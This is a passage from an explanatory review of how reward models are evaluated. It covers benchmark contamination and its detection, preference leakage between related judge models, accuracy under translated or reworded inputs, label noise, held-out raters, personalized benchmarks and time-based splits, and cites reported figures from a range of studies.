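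The result is good evidence that the matching Magpie prompts did not account for Skywork's high scores. It is weak evidence about leakage in general because it concerns shared prompts, not shared labels. The half-point gains come from one retraining per model, and the paper mentions early stopping only for the retrained models, so the cleaning may not be the only difference between the old and new models. The smaller model was also built on Llama 3.1 8B, and cleaning Skywork's data would not have removed any exposure to RewardBench prompts from Meta's training.

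Leaked answers can have a much larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a language model trained on 15,000 clean examples with one trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated model solved 53.3% of the benchmark problems on average, and the clean one solved 42.5%. The contamination was extreme, and the benchmarks consisted of mathematics and science problems rather than comparisons.

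### Near-duplicates and the limits of matching

Developers still rely on n-gram matching because it takes little enough compute to run on an entire training corpus. *K2-Horizon* (2026) checked all the training data for a family of open language models against 208 benchmarks, looking for shared runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper acknowledges that this misses paraphrased or translated items.

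Small formatting changes can also defeat n-gram matching. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, notes that it can miss multiple-choice questions with reshuffled options, or with "a." in place of "A)". Wang tested whether a later Skywork reward model, trained on 40 million unreleased comparisons, had overfitted to the JudgeBench benchmark. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters in the responses, a change that should not affect which response is correct. The model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points.

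The drop is about 21 questions, compared with seven to nine for the other models. This suggests that the model depended on the benchmark's template. Wang doesn't claim that the drop proves contamination, since a model can learn a template without seeing the test questions.

Embeddings can find reworded text that n-grams miss. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, and two texts count as similar if the cosine of the angle between their embeddings is close to 1. But two mathematics problems can have very similar embeddings and different answers. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, compared several removal rules on sixteen mathematics training sets and six benchmarks. Two reviewers, who did not know the rules' results, judged whether 594 pairs of training and benchmark problems were real overlaps. The precision and recall below are for the 146 pairs whose training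 sets and benchmark questions Xin did not use for calibration.

| Removal rule | Flagged pairs that were real overlaps (precision) | Real overlaps flagged (recall) | Items removed from 1.67 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match or word overlap | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, or similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| The same, or similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
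| The same, or similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Matching plus a language-model judge | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

In a separate sample, the 0.80 rule would have removed 59 training problems, 52 of which were distinct from every benchmark problem they resembled. No similarity threshold reached Xin's target of 90% precision on the calibration data. A threshold of 0.95 gave 21% precision on that data and 82% on the separate pairs, so a threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another. The judge did much better, but recall covers only overlaps that the initial search found.

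Nvidia's pipeline for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also combines these methods. It picks candidates using embeddings and runs of 8 and 13 words, then uses a language model to identify which are contaminated. It compares only the prompts, so for preference data it would not show whether the responses or labels had leaked.

Open-ended prompts need a different rule, because two people who ask for a formal cover letter will use similar words. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removed a training prompt if it matched a test prompt exactly, or if the two shared both n-grams and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a named person. The rule removed 27 of 12,999 prompts.

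Researchers also disagree about what a duplicate is. Xin's reviewers treated a problem with the same template but different numbers as a different problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Many of the problems Xin wanted to keep would probably be duplicates under this definition. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 and found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces, both programming benchmarks. No standard cleaning method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

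They then tested how such duplicates affect scores. They split MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into two halves of 125 items, made synthetic duplicates of one half, and trained Olmo 3 on them. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88% on both halves, including the one whose items had no duplicates in the training data. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates had almost no effect. In a more realistic experiment, 500 of 10,000 training examples were duplicates, four for each item in one half. In all three models tested, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates.

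A split by prompt would not expose this kind of gain, because the score rises on prompts that are new to the model. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also testing on a related benchmark from another source. In their experiment, accuracy on the related benchmark for MuSR stayed flat, but it was near chance from the start, so this is weak evidence that the improvement was specific to MuSR. Training on duplicates of MBPP problems raised performance on another programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, so some of what the model learned was more general.

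Developers can also clean the test set, which requires no retraining. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on a family of small language models, removed suspected overlaps from its benchmarks and compared the scores before and after. Most scores changed by no more than 2.5 points, and several rose slightly. The comparison is reassuring only if the detection method found most of the overlaps and the remaining items are about as difficult as those removed.

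### Preference leakage

A test can also favour a model when its training and test sets have no text in common. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models acting as judges favour models trained on data from a language model related to the judge. The judge and the model that generated the data are related if they are the same model, if one was developed from the other, or if both belong to the same model family.

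Their main experiment used 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each responded to every prompt, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each model's responses. Pairs of students then answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models judged the answers.

For a pair of judges A and B, let w(A, B) be the win rate that judge B gives to the student trained on A's responses, and let m(A) be the average of w(A, A) and w(A, B). The preference leakage score is:

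score = ½ × [(w(A, A) − m(A)) / m(A) + (w(B, B) − m(B)) / m(B)]

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. A score of zero means that, on balance, the judges do not favour their own students.

| Judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
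| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For evenly matched students, a score of 27.9% means a win rate of about 64% from their own judge and 36% from the other. The effect was large whenever Gemini was one of the judges and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. It therefore doesn't apply to all judges, and three are too few to show how common it is. Li and colleagues also found that the effect grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the related model.

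The experiment tested models that write responses, but a similar problem probably affects reward models. If GPT-4o labels a whole preference dataset, a reward model trained on part of it can learn GPT-4o's preferences in style and format, which will raise its score on the remaining comparisons. Splitting by prompt doesn't prevent this, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data. The score is a fair estimate of agreement with GPT-4o, but it may overestimate agreement with people. Checking this requires a test set with human labels. A related bias, in which reward models give higher scores to text from their own model family, matters more once a policy trains against them.

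### Leakage before preference training

Most reward models start from an existing language model, so leakage may have happened before their developers collected any comparisons. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) found strong evidence of leakage in some base models (language models not yet trained as assistants). The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after their answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out its full question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, none of which was in the input. One model reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

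They did this for twenty benchmarks, then recalculated the average scores with every leaked item marked wrong. In the table below, HumanEval is a programming benchmark and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
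| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE went from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked items without remembering them, but the method also misses paraphrases and anything the model saw but did not write out. Four models are too few to establish the trend in the paper's title, although the differences between them are very large.

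None of the twenty benchmarks consists of preference comparisons. The likely risk for reward models is indirect. A reward model built on a contaminated base model might pick the correct response because it has memorized the answer. The size of that risk depends on where a benchmark's questions come from. JudgeBench takes its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and no model leaked more than 0.4% of MMLU-Pro.

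A developer can't remove this kind of leakage by splitting preference data differently. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes how benchmark builders put a distinctive string of characters in test files so that others can filter them out of training data, and collect test problems dated after a model's training cutoff. RewardBench 2 uses newly collected prompts for a similar reason. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), another benchmark, excluded reward models known to have trained on similar datasets. That works only when developers disclose their training data, so Wang also proposes benchmarks that keep their comparisons private.

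## Accuracy and calibration on new prompts and new responses

A split that prevents leakage doesn't by itself measure how much accuracy a reward model loses on unfamiliar text. One way to isolate this loss is to reword or translate the inputs in a fixed set of labelled comparisons, keep the labels, and compare the model's accuracy before and after the change. Because the comparisons are the same, a drop in accuracy can't come from having picked harder ones.

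### Translated prompts and responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a public OpenAssistant reward model and the Summarize from Feedback dataset, in which each prompt is a text and the two responses are summaries of it. The model had learned from English text of the same kind. The researchers machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, German and Spanish, one language at a time, and averaged the results.

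| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29 ± 0.08% | 10.8 ± 0.21% |
| English | Translated | 65.69 ± 0.52% | 20.03 ± 0.56% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44 ± 0.73% | 19.8 ± 0.54% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, translating the prompts by 2.0, and translating both by 7.9. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three languages. The three languages gave similar results. With English prompts, accuracy was 65.5% for French responses, 65.2% for German and 66.4% for Spanish.

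Calibration got worse with translated responses and better with translated prompts. A likely reason is that the model was already overconfident on the English data. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives about 87% on the English data, 86% with translated responses and 81% with translated prompts. If so, translated responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but confidence by only one point. Translated prompts lowered accuracy by two points and confidence by about six, which brought confidence closer to accuracy. A developer who sends low-confidence comparisons to human raters would therefore get little warning that translated responses were causing more mistakes.

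Text is either translated or not, so LeVine and colleagues also changed words at random, at rates they could control. At a rate of 25%, part of one prompt read "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". Accuracy fell as the rate rose. With small changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. With large changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text, but good calibration doesn't make near-random predictions useful. The researchers doubt that the original labels still apply to heavily changed text.

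Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than expected. This suggests that the reward model judged the summaries largely without checking them against the text they summarized. If so, translated prompts did little harm because the model made little use of the prompt, and a reward model that relies more on the prompt might lose more accuracy. Translation errors may also exaggerate the effect of translated responses, since a bad translation can turn the better summary into the worse one. The experiment covers one reward model and one task, so it is stronger evidence that prompt and response shifts can have different effects than that response shifts always matter more.

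The researchers also tried to detect the shift from the scores r₁ and r₂ of the two responses, using the quantity −ln(e^r₁ + e^r₂), which is higher when both scores are low. The AUROC, here the chance that a shifted comparison gets a higher value than an unshifted one, was 0.63 for translated prompts, 0.73 for translated responses and 0.77 for both. These results are modest. One difficulty is that the quantity depends on the overall level of the scores, which the training loss doesn't fix.

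### Responses from other generators

In most deployments, the responses change because a different language model writes them. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write longer responses. Implicit reward models score responses using the probabilities of a policy trained directly on comparisons. In one result the survey cites, their accuracy dropped by up to 7% when a different policy wrote the responses, and they generalized worse than ordinary reward models.

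That figure is a maximum, so the typical loss was probably smaller. The survey also incorrectly attributes the 65.69% accuracy in the experiment by LeVine and colleagues to replacing words at random, when that was the accuracy on translated responses. Neither result comes from holding out whole generators from an ordinary reward model's training data, and such evidence is scarce.

It would be valuable because a new policy's responses may be both unfamiliar in style and closer to one another in quality. Closer quality would make the comparisons harder for any reward model, including one trained on that policy's responses.

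### Rewording the same comparisons

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied the before-and-after design to stronger reward models. They rewrote items from RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged. Some rewrites imitate ordinary variation, such as paraphrases, typing errors and text converted to speech and back. Others are artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks around each text, or adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one.

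Tests of ten leading reward models showed large losses in accuracy, with one of the clearest in mathematics. In RewardBench, every preferred math solution has its final answer in a box, and every rejected one has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case. A random holdout from the same source would not have revealed this dependence on format, because its items would have had the same pattern.

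The researchers also trained their own reward model in the standard way. The table shows its accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench, with the losses from paraphrases separated from the rest.

| Part of RewardBench | Original accuracy | Accuracy after all rewrites | Loss from paraphrases | Loss from other rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points |
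| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points | 21.9 points |

The paraphrase column is more relevant for a developer who expects users to phrase things differently. Its losses of 5 to 12 points are in the same range as the 6.6-point loss from translated responses. The last column shows larger losses, but it includes deliberately misleading rewrites that few users would produce, as well as some common changes, such as typing errors.

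Paraphrasing is an imperfect test because Llama 3 70B rewrote the prompt and both responses, which moved all the text towards one model's style. A rewrite could also fix the flaw that had caused a response to be rejected. Some of the drop in performance on paraphrased data may therefore come from labels that are no longer correct.

Wu and colleagues then trained a second reward model with an extra loss term that penalized differences between the scores of a text and its paraphrase. This model lost less accuracy after rewriting than the standard model in all four parts, for example 7.9 points instead of 15.3 on chat. On the original items it was 1.7 to 5.7 points less accurate than the standard model, so a developer who tested only on those items would have preferred the standard model in all four parts. On the rewritten items, the second model was more accurate in every part except safety.

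### Prompts that change which response is right

A reward model should ignore changes in wording but respond when the request itself changes. *RMGAP* mainly tests the second ability. It takes prompts from public benchmarks and uses a pool of seven language models to write four responses to each, in clearly different styles. The styles vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.

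A language model then read the four responses together and wrote a new prompt for each one, describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice. For a question about armed robbery, the new prompt for a terse, formal response asked for a precise definition to use in legal documents. The new prompt for a long, casual response asked how to explain armed robbery to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Language models then wrote two paraphrases of every new prompt, so each of the 1,097 items in the benchmark has four responses and twelve prompts.

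Because each response is right for one of the four situations and wrong for the other three, a reward model can't do well by always favouring the same style. A model that ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time. The summarization model tested by LeVine and colleagues relied very little on its prompts, and a similar model would do badly here.

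The researchers evaluated 24 reward models, counting a general language model once for each way they prompted it. The last column below shows how often a model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking for all phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
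| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each from 1 to 10 | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

The highest best-of-four accuracy was 49.27%. The gap between this and a pairwise accuracy of 75% or 90% from another test doesn't measure the loss from new prompts, because picking the best of four is harder and has a lower chance level. If the Skywork model's pairwise errors were independent, its 70% pairwise accuracy would lead it to pick the best response only 34% of the time (0.70³). It picked the best response 49% of the time, so its errors tend to occur on the same items.

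A rough correction for guessing expresses each score as a share of the distance from chance to perfect. The Skywork model's pairwise accuracy becomes (69.97 − 50) / 50, or 40%, and its best-of-four result becomes (49.16 − 25) / 75, or 32%, so the gap shrinks from 21 points to 8. The adjusted figures still don't measure distribution shift, because the benchmark has no matching set of ordinary comparisons on which to score the same models. The benchmark also defines the right answer by how well it fits the request, whereas many other tests define it by general quality.

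Some of the lowest results are due to ties. Llama 3.1 8B, scoring responses from 1 to 10, got 30.0% of pairs right, well below guessing. Whole-number scores often tie, and the benchmark's formula gives no credit for a tie. Qwen3-235B's low consistency may be due to changes in response order as well as phrasing, because the researchers shuffled the four responses each time they asked for a ranking.

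Language models wrote all the text in *RMGAP*, and the labels come from how the prompts were written, not from people's choices. Other language models filtered the items, and the researchers inspected 20% of them by hand. They say it is unknown whether the reward models would rank in the same order on human-written prompts and responses. The results are good evidence that current reward models only partly account for an explicit request for a certain style, but the results do not estimate a model's accuracy on any particular service's traffic.

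### A random holdout beside an outside benchmark

Unlike *RMGAP*, *ResponseRank* reports results on both a random holdout and an outside benchmark for the same trained models. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref and tested them on held-out MultiPref comparisons and on RewardBench 2, repeating each experiment 30 times with different random splits. They compared standard training with methods that also use the strength of each preference, and with a control that replaced the strengths with random ones.

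| Training method | MultiPref holdout | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, two passes through the data | 74.2% | 51.1% |
| Standard, three passes | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| Strength as stated by the rater | 73.9% | 53.2% |
| Random strengths | 72.2% | 47.7% |

After three passes, the standard model scores 18 points lower on RewardBench 2, but the two columns have different chance levels. Most RewardBench 2 items require picking the best of four responses, so guessing gets about 25%. If the scores are rescaled so that chance is 0% and perfect is 100%, they are about 42% and 37%, a gap of only five points. The two tests also differ in prompts, generators, raters and difficulty, so even this smaller gap has several possible causes.

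Changes within each column are easier to interpret because the test stays the same. The third pass through the data lowered holdout accuracy by 3.3 points, far more than the margin of error. It raised the RewardBench 2 score by 1.5 points, which could be chance. Training with random strengths instead of the standard three passes raised the holdout score by 1.3 points and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.9.

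The two tests differed even more in the measured effect of training set size. With three passes, training on all of the data instead of a tenth changed the holdout score from 71.0% to 70.9% and the RewardBench 2 score from 33.2% to 52.6%. With two passes, the holdout score rose by 2.4 points and the RewardBench 2 score by 21.2. A developer using only the holdout would have seen little or no benefit from the additional data.

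The researchers suggest that extra training teaches a model some skills that transfer, such as recognizing off-topic responses, but also makes it overfit to other patterns. The gain from the third pass came mostly from the part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether a response keeps to the prompt.

The holdout in this experiment was also not a test on new prompts. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, or about two per prompt, and the researchers split it by comparison. If a test comparison's prompt has one other comparison, that other comparison has about an 80% chance of being in the training set. The holdout's labels were also cleaner than the training labels, because the researchers trained on one randomly chosen rater per comparison but tested against the majority of four. Splitting by prompt and scoring against single raters might have given a lower figure for the same reward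 model.

### A worse model, harder comparisons or noisier labels

A reward model can score lower on a new test because it handles the new inputs worse, because the two responses in each pair are closer in quality, or because the labels contain more errors. Training on more suitable data would help only in the first case.

Label errors alone can produce a substantial drop. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a reward model with true accuracy a will score

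measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 77% if 5% of the labels are wrong and 68% if 20% are wrong. Its score would be nine points lower on the noisier test even though its true accuracy was the same.

Translation and paraphrase experiments mostly avoid this problem by keeping the comparisons and labels fixed. When a test consists of entirely new comparisons, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as how often two raters agree. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If both responses are equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.86 means the raters agreed on 93% of comparisons.

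Kappa also limits how well any model can predict one rater's choices. Suppose a share p of raters prefer the more popular response in a given comparison. A perfect model always picks that response and matches a random rater with probability p, while two independent raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The perfect model's average accuracy therefore lies between (1 + κ)/2 and (1 + √κ)/2, where κ is kappa. It is at the lower bound if raters are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and at the upper bound if the split is the same on every comparison.

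In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured rater agreement on agent trajectories, which most reward models have rarely had to score. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, and its trajectory is the full record of its messages, tool calls and the results. The researchers built 1,171 comparisons between a good and a worse trajectory for the same task. About 70% of the trajectories are unedited attempts by various language models, and the rest contain errors that the researchers introduced. A panel of language models supplied the labels, and two people then independently judged a sample from each type of task.

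| Type of task | Kappa | Range for a perfect model | Best reward model that outputs a score | Best general language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 0.86 | 93–96% | 58.5% | 84.8% |
| Missing or irrelevant tools | 0.81 | 91–95% | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Recovering from errors | 0.75 | 88–93% | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| Complex planning (four subsets) | 0.71 | 86–92% | 66.2–79.9% | 68.8–84.6% |

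The third column applies the formula above to the kappas that Wang and colleagues report. It is only a guide, because kappa measures how well the two people agree with each other, not with the panel's labels.

The results for unsafe requests are evidence against label noise as an explanation. Raters agreed most often on these tasks, yet the reward models that output a score got only 49% to 59% right. GPT-5 got 84.8%, so the comparisons were not impossibly difficult. There were only 51 comparisons, but the 26-point gap between GPT-5 and the best reward model is unlikely to be due to chance. However, GPT-5 might share some preferences with the language models on the panel.

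These results don't show how much of the weakness comes from distribution shift. GPT-5 may be a better judge of any text, and the reward models have no score on a matched set of ordinary responses. On recovery from errors, the best reward model did as well as the best general judge, so it can judge at least some kinds of trajectories. The researchers suggest that explicit error messages make those comparisons easier.

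Accuracy also varied with input length. It was fairly stable below about 4,000 tokens, but several judges fell below 50% on inputs above 32,000. Trajectories average between about 1,200 and 6,600 tokens, depending on the group of tasks, so there can't be many comparisons at the longest lengths, and the exact size of the drop there is uncertain.

A developer can isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs by training a reference model on the new kind of comparison, starting from the same language model and using a similar amount of data. Suppose a reward model scores 76% on its random holdout and 64% on comparisons from a new domain, and the reference model scores 72% on those same comparisons. Then eight of the twelve lost points come from training on a different kind of data, and four come from harder comparisons or noisier labels. If kappa is the same for both test sets, the four points are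 probably due to harder comparisons.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a paper on agents that handle private information, supplies the reference half of such an experiment by measuring accuracy on comparisons held out from the same dataset. It trained several language models to predict which of two responses people preferred. On the 200 held-out comparisons, the models' accuracy was 0.43 to 0.52 before this training, which the paper describes as near chance. Training raised accuracy by 0.29 to 0.34, and the best model, with about 4 billion parameters, reached 0.83.

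The labels must therefore be consistent enough, and the comparisons easy enough, for a small model to get about 83% of them right, give or take five points. If a general reward model of similar size scored 60% on these comparisons, label noise and difficulty could not explain most of the shortfall. The untrained language models can't substitute for that general reward model, because they had not yet learned to predict preferences in any domain.

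## New raters, new users and later dates

A comparison keeps its label when it is translated or paraphrased, but in real use the correct label can change even when the text doesn't. Suppose one rater prefers the warm response to the user who is panicking about a presentation, and another prefers the blunt one. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the responses has to score one response higher or tie them, so it gets 50% on these two labels however good it is. Only a model that also receives information about the rater can predict both labels correctly.

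Suppose 70% of the raters in the training data prefer the warm response. The best-fitting score difference is 0.85, which gives the warm response a probability of 0.70. On a random holdout, the model predicts 70% of these labels correctly and is perfectly calibrated. If only 40% of the eventual users prefer the warm response, the model's accuracy falls to 40%, but it still predicts 70%. The holdout doesn't measure this drop because its labels come from the original raters.

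New instructions can also change the labels that the same raters give. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's labellers prioritised helpfulness when they labelled training data for InstructGPT, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. These priorities can favour different responses to a harmful request.

### OpenAI's held-out labellers

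The same paper includes an early test of reward models on unfamiliar raters. OpenAI divided its roughly 40 contractors into five groups, then trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth. It held out each group in turn and used three random seeds. The models predicted the choices of held-out labellers with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labellers in their training set.

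The gap of 2.8 percentage points is small but larger than the stated uncertainty. Both figures come from the same models, so different amounts of training data can't explain it. Some of the gap could be ordinary overfitting if the 72.4% includes comparisons the models had trained on. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a familiar labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have. A perfect model that ignored the rater would get between 73% and 84% by the formula used earlier for agent trajectories.

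The conditions here favoured generalization. OpenAI chose all the contractors with the same screening test, which covered sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. It gave them the same training and detailed instructions, and researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. The held-out group was therefore similar to eight more people hired in the same way. The result is weak evidence about end users, who lack this training and whose intentions a labeller has to guess from the prompt.

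OpenAI also hired a separate group of labellers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original labellers. This is evidence about the policy, not the reward model's accuracy, because labellers can disagree about many individual responses and still agree on which policy is better when the difference in quality is large. The paper calls for more work on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree.

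### Larger and more varied groups

*PEBS* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating reward-model scores to individual raters, uses a held-out-rater split. Its data are 26,876 comparisons from PRISM, a preference dataset that identifies which participant made each judgment. The comparisons come from 1,391 participants in 75 countries, with 1,113 participants in the training set and the other 278 in the test set. A reward model with 7 billion parameters got 64.00% of the test comparisons right, about three percentage points more than one with 0.5 billion.

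These raters are much more varied than OpenAI's contractors. To measure how much accuracy the model lost on new raters, we would need to compare the 64% with its score on new comparisons from participants in the training data. The 5.6-point difference from OpenAI's 69.6% can't isolate that loss, because the prompts, responses and models all differ.

The developer also has to decide what the model may know about a new rater. If a service has no record of a new user, the model should receive nothing about the held-out raters. If it will have ten earlier choices from each user, the test can supply ten of each held-out rater's comparisons as input and score the model on the rest. A third test, on raters who are in the training set, shows how much a longer history with each person helps. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) likewise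 separates seen from unseen annotators, though for ratings of qualities such as toxicity and safety instead of preferences between responses. The crossed split of prompts and raters also gives separate scores for seen and unseen raters on new prompts.

None of this is possible if a dataset stores only the majority label. Dropping comparisons on which raters disagree also removes the cases where a change of rater matters most. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that scores from reward models and language-model judges match people's ratings of responses to open-ended requests less well where raters disagree. The researchers suspect this is because models learn mainly from examples with high agreement. They also find that reward models often give clearly different scores to responses that people, on average, rate about equally.

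A change of raters may affect the order of models less than it affects their scores. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) measures how well the reasons a model gives for a judgment match people's reasons. The researchers also scored several models on a second benchmark with different annotators and a new domain, creative writing. The models' rankings on the two benchmarks had a Spearman correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. However, a model could give reasons like a person's and still predict that person's choice incorrectly, so this result doesn't establish that rankings by pairwise accuracy are equally stable.

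### Labels built around one user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 comparisons on the arts, lifestyle and society, each for a different user. The right answer in each comparison depends on what that user wants. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs each question with the user's earlier posts and a list of points that a good answer should cover for that user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the preferred response with access to this list and the rejected response with instructions to avoid the listed points.

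Human annotators scored every response from 1 to 5. On coverage of the user's points, the preferred responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 across the three topics, and the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. The preferred responses also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on helpfulness. The two responses therefore also differ, by a smaller amount, in general quality, although Ma and colleagues conclude that they differ only in personal fit.

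By default, the reward models did not receive the user's history. Their best accuracy on any topic was 75.94%, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 98–99% when it had the user's list. Accuracy without the list can exceed 50% because many of the points, such as advice to talk to one's supervisor, would improve the answer for almost anyone. The benchmark also has no comparison that two users label in opposite ways, so ignoring the user does not set a fixed limit on a model's accuracy, as it does in the example of the warm and blunt responses. The labels were derived from the lists, and no user chose between the two responses.

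Adding a user's raw history to the input made standard reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn the history into a predicted list mostly fixed this, and often made accuracy higher than it was without the history. Information about a new user therefore helps only if the reward model can interpret it, and a realistic test has to supply it in the form the deployed system will use.

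Ma and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark's ranking of reward models predicted how useful they were. They tested six reward models in best-of-n selection with 16 responses, and in training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger language model judged its responses against each user's list. The table orders the reward models by average accuracy across the three topics.

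| Reward model | Average accuracy | Rank in best-of-n | Rank in PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 2 | 2 |

The Spearman correlation with the benchmark ranking was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. For n models without ties, it is

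ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 26 for best-of-n, and 16 of that comes from InternLM2 1.8B, which was last on the benchmark and second in use. Leaving it out and ranking the other five again raises the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90.

A result that depends this heavily on one model can't establish whether the benchmark predicts performance. A random ranking of the six models would do at least as well about a third of the time for best-of-n and a quarter of the time for PPO. Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are reliable because each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand comparisons per topic. That many comparisons make each model's accuracy fairly precise, but six models are still a small sample, and the Skywork 1B and 3B models are only 0.1 points apart.

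The model that scored highest on the benchmark did turn out to be the best of the six for both uses. The benchmark's correlations were also higher than those of two earlier sets of personalized comparisons, drawn from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, which were between 0.03 and 0.14. With only six models, this is a weak reason to prefer the benchmark.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

A forward split repeats a time-based split with a moving cut-off date. With a year of data, for example, the first model might train on January to June and the second on February to July, and each would be tested on every later month. The training periods are the same length so that later models don't have an advantage merely from training on more months of data.

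If the developer tests both models on the same September comparisons, any difference between their scores comes from their training. When some of September's raters are new, a drop in accuracy could come from the change of raters or from existing raters changing their minds. The developer can tell which by separately measuring accuracy on comparisons from raters who worked throughout the year.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) ran this kind of test on moral preferences. Participants read descriptions of two hypothetical patients and chose which one should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and expected gain in years of life. Each session had 60 comparisons, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed the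 attention checks.

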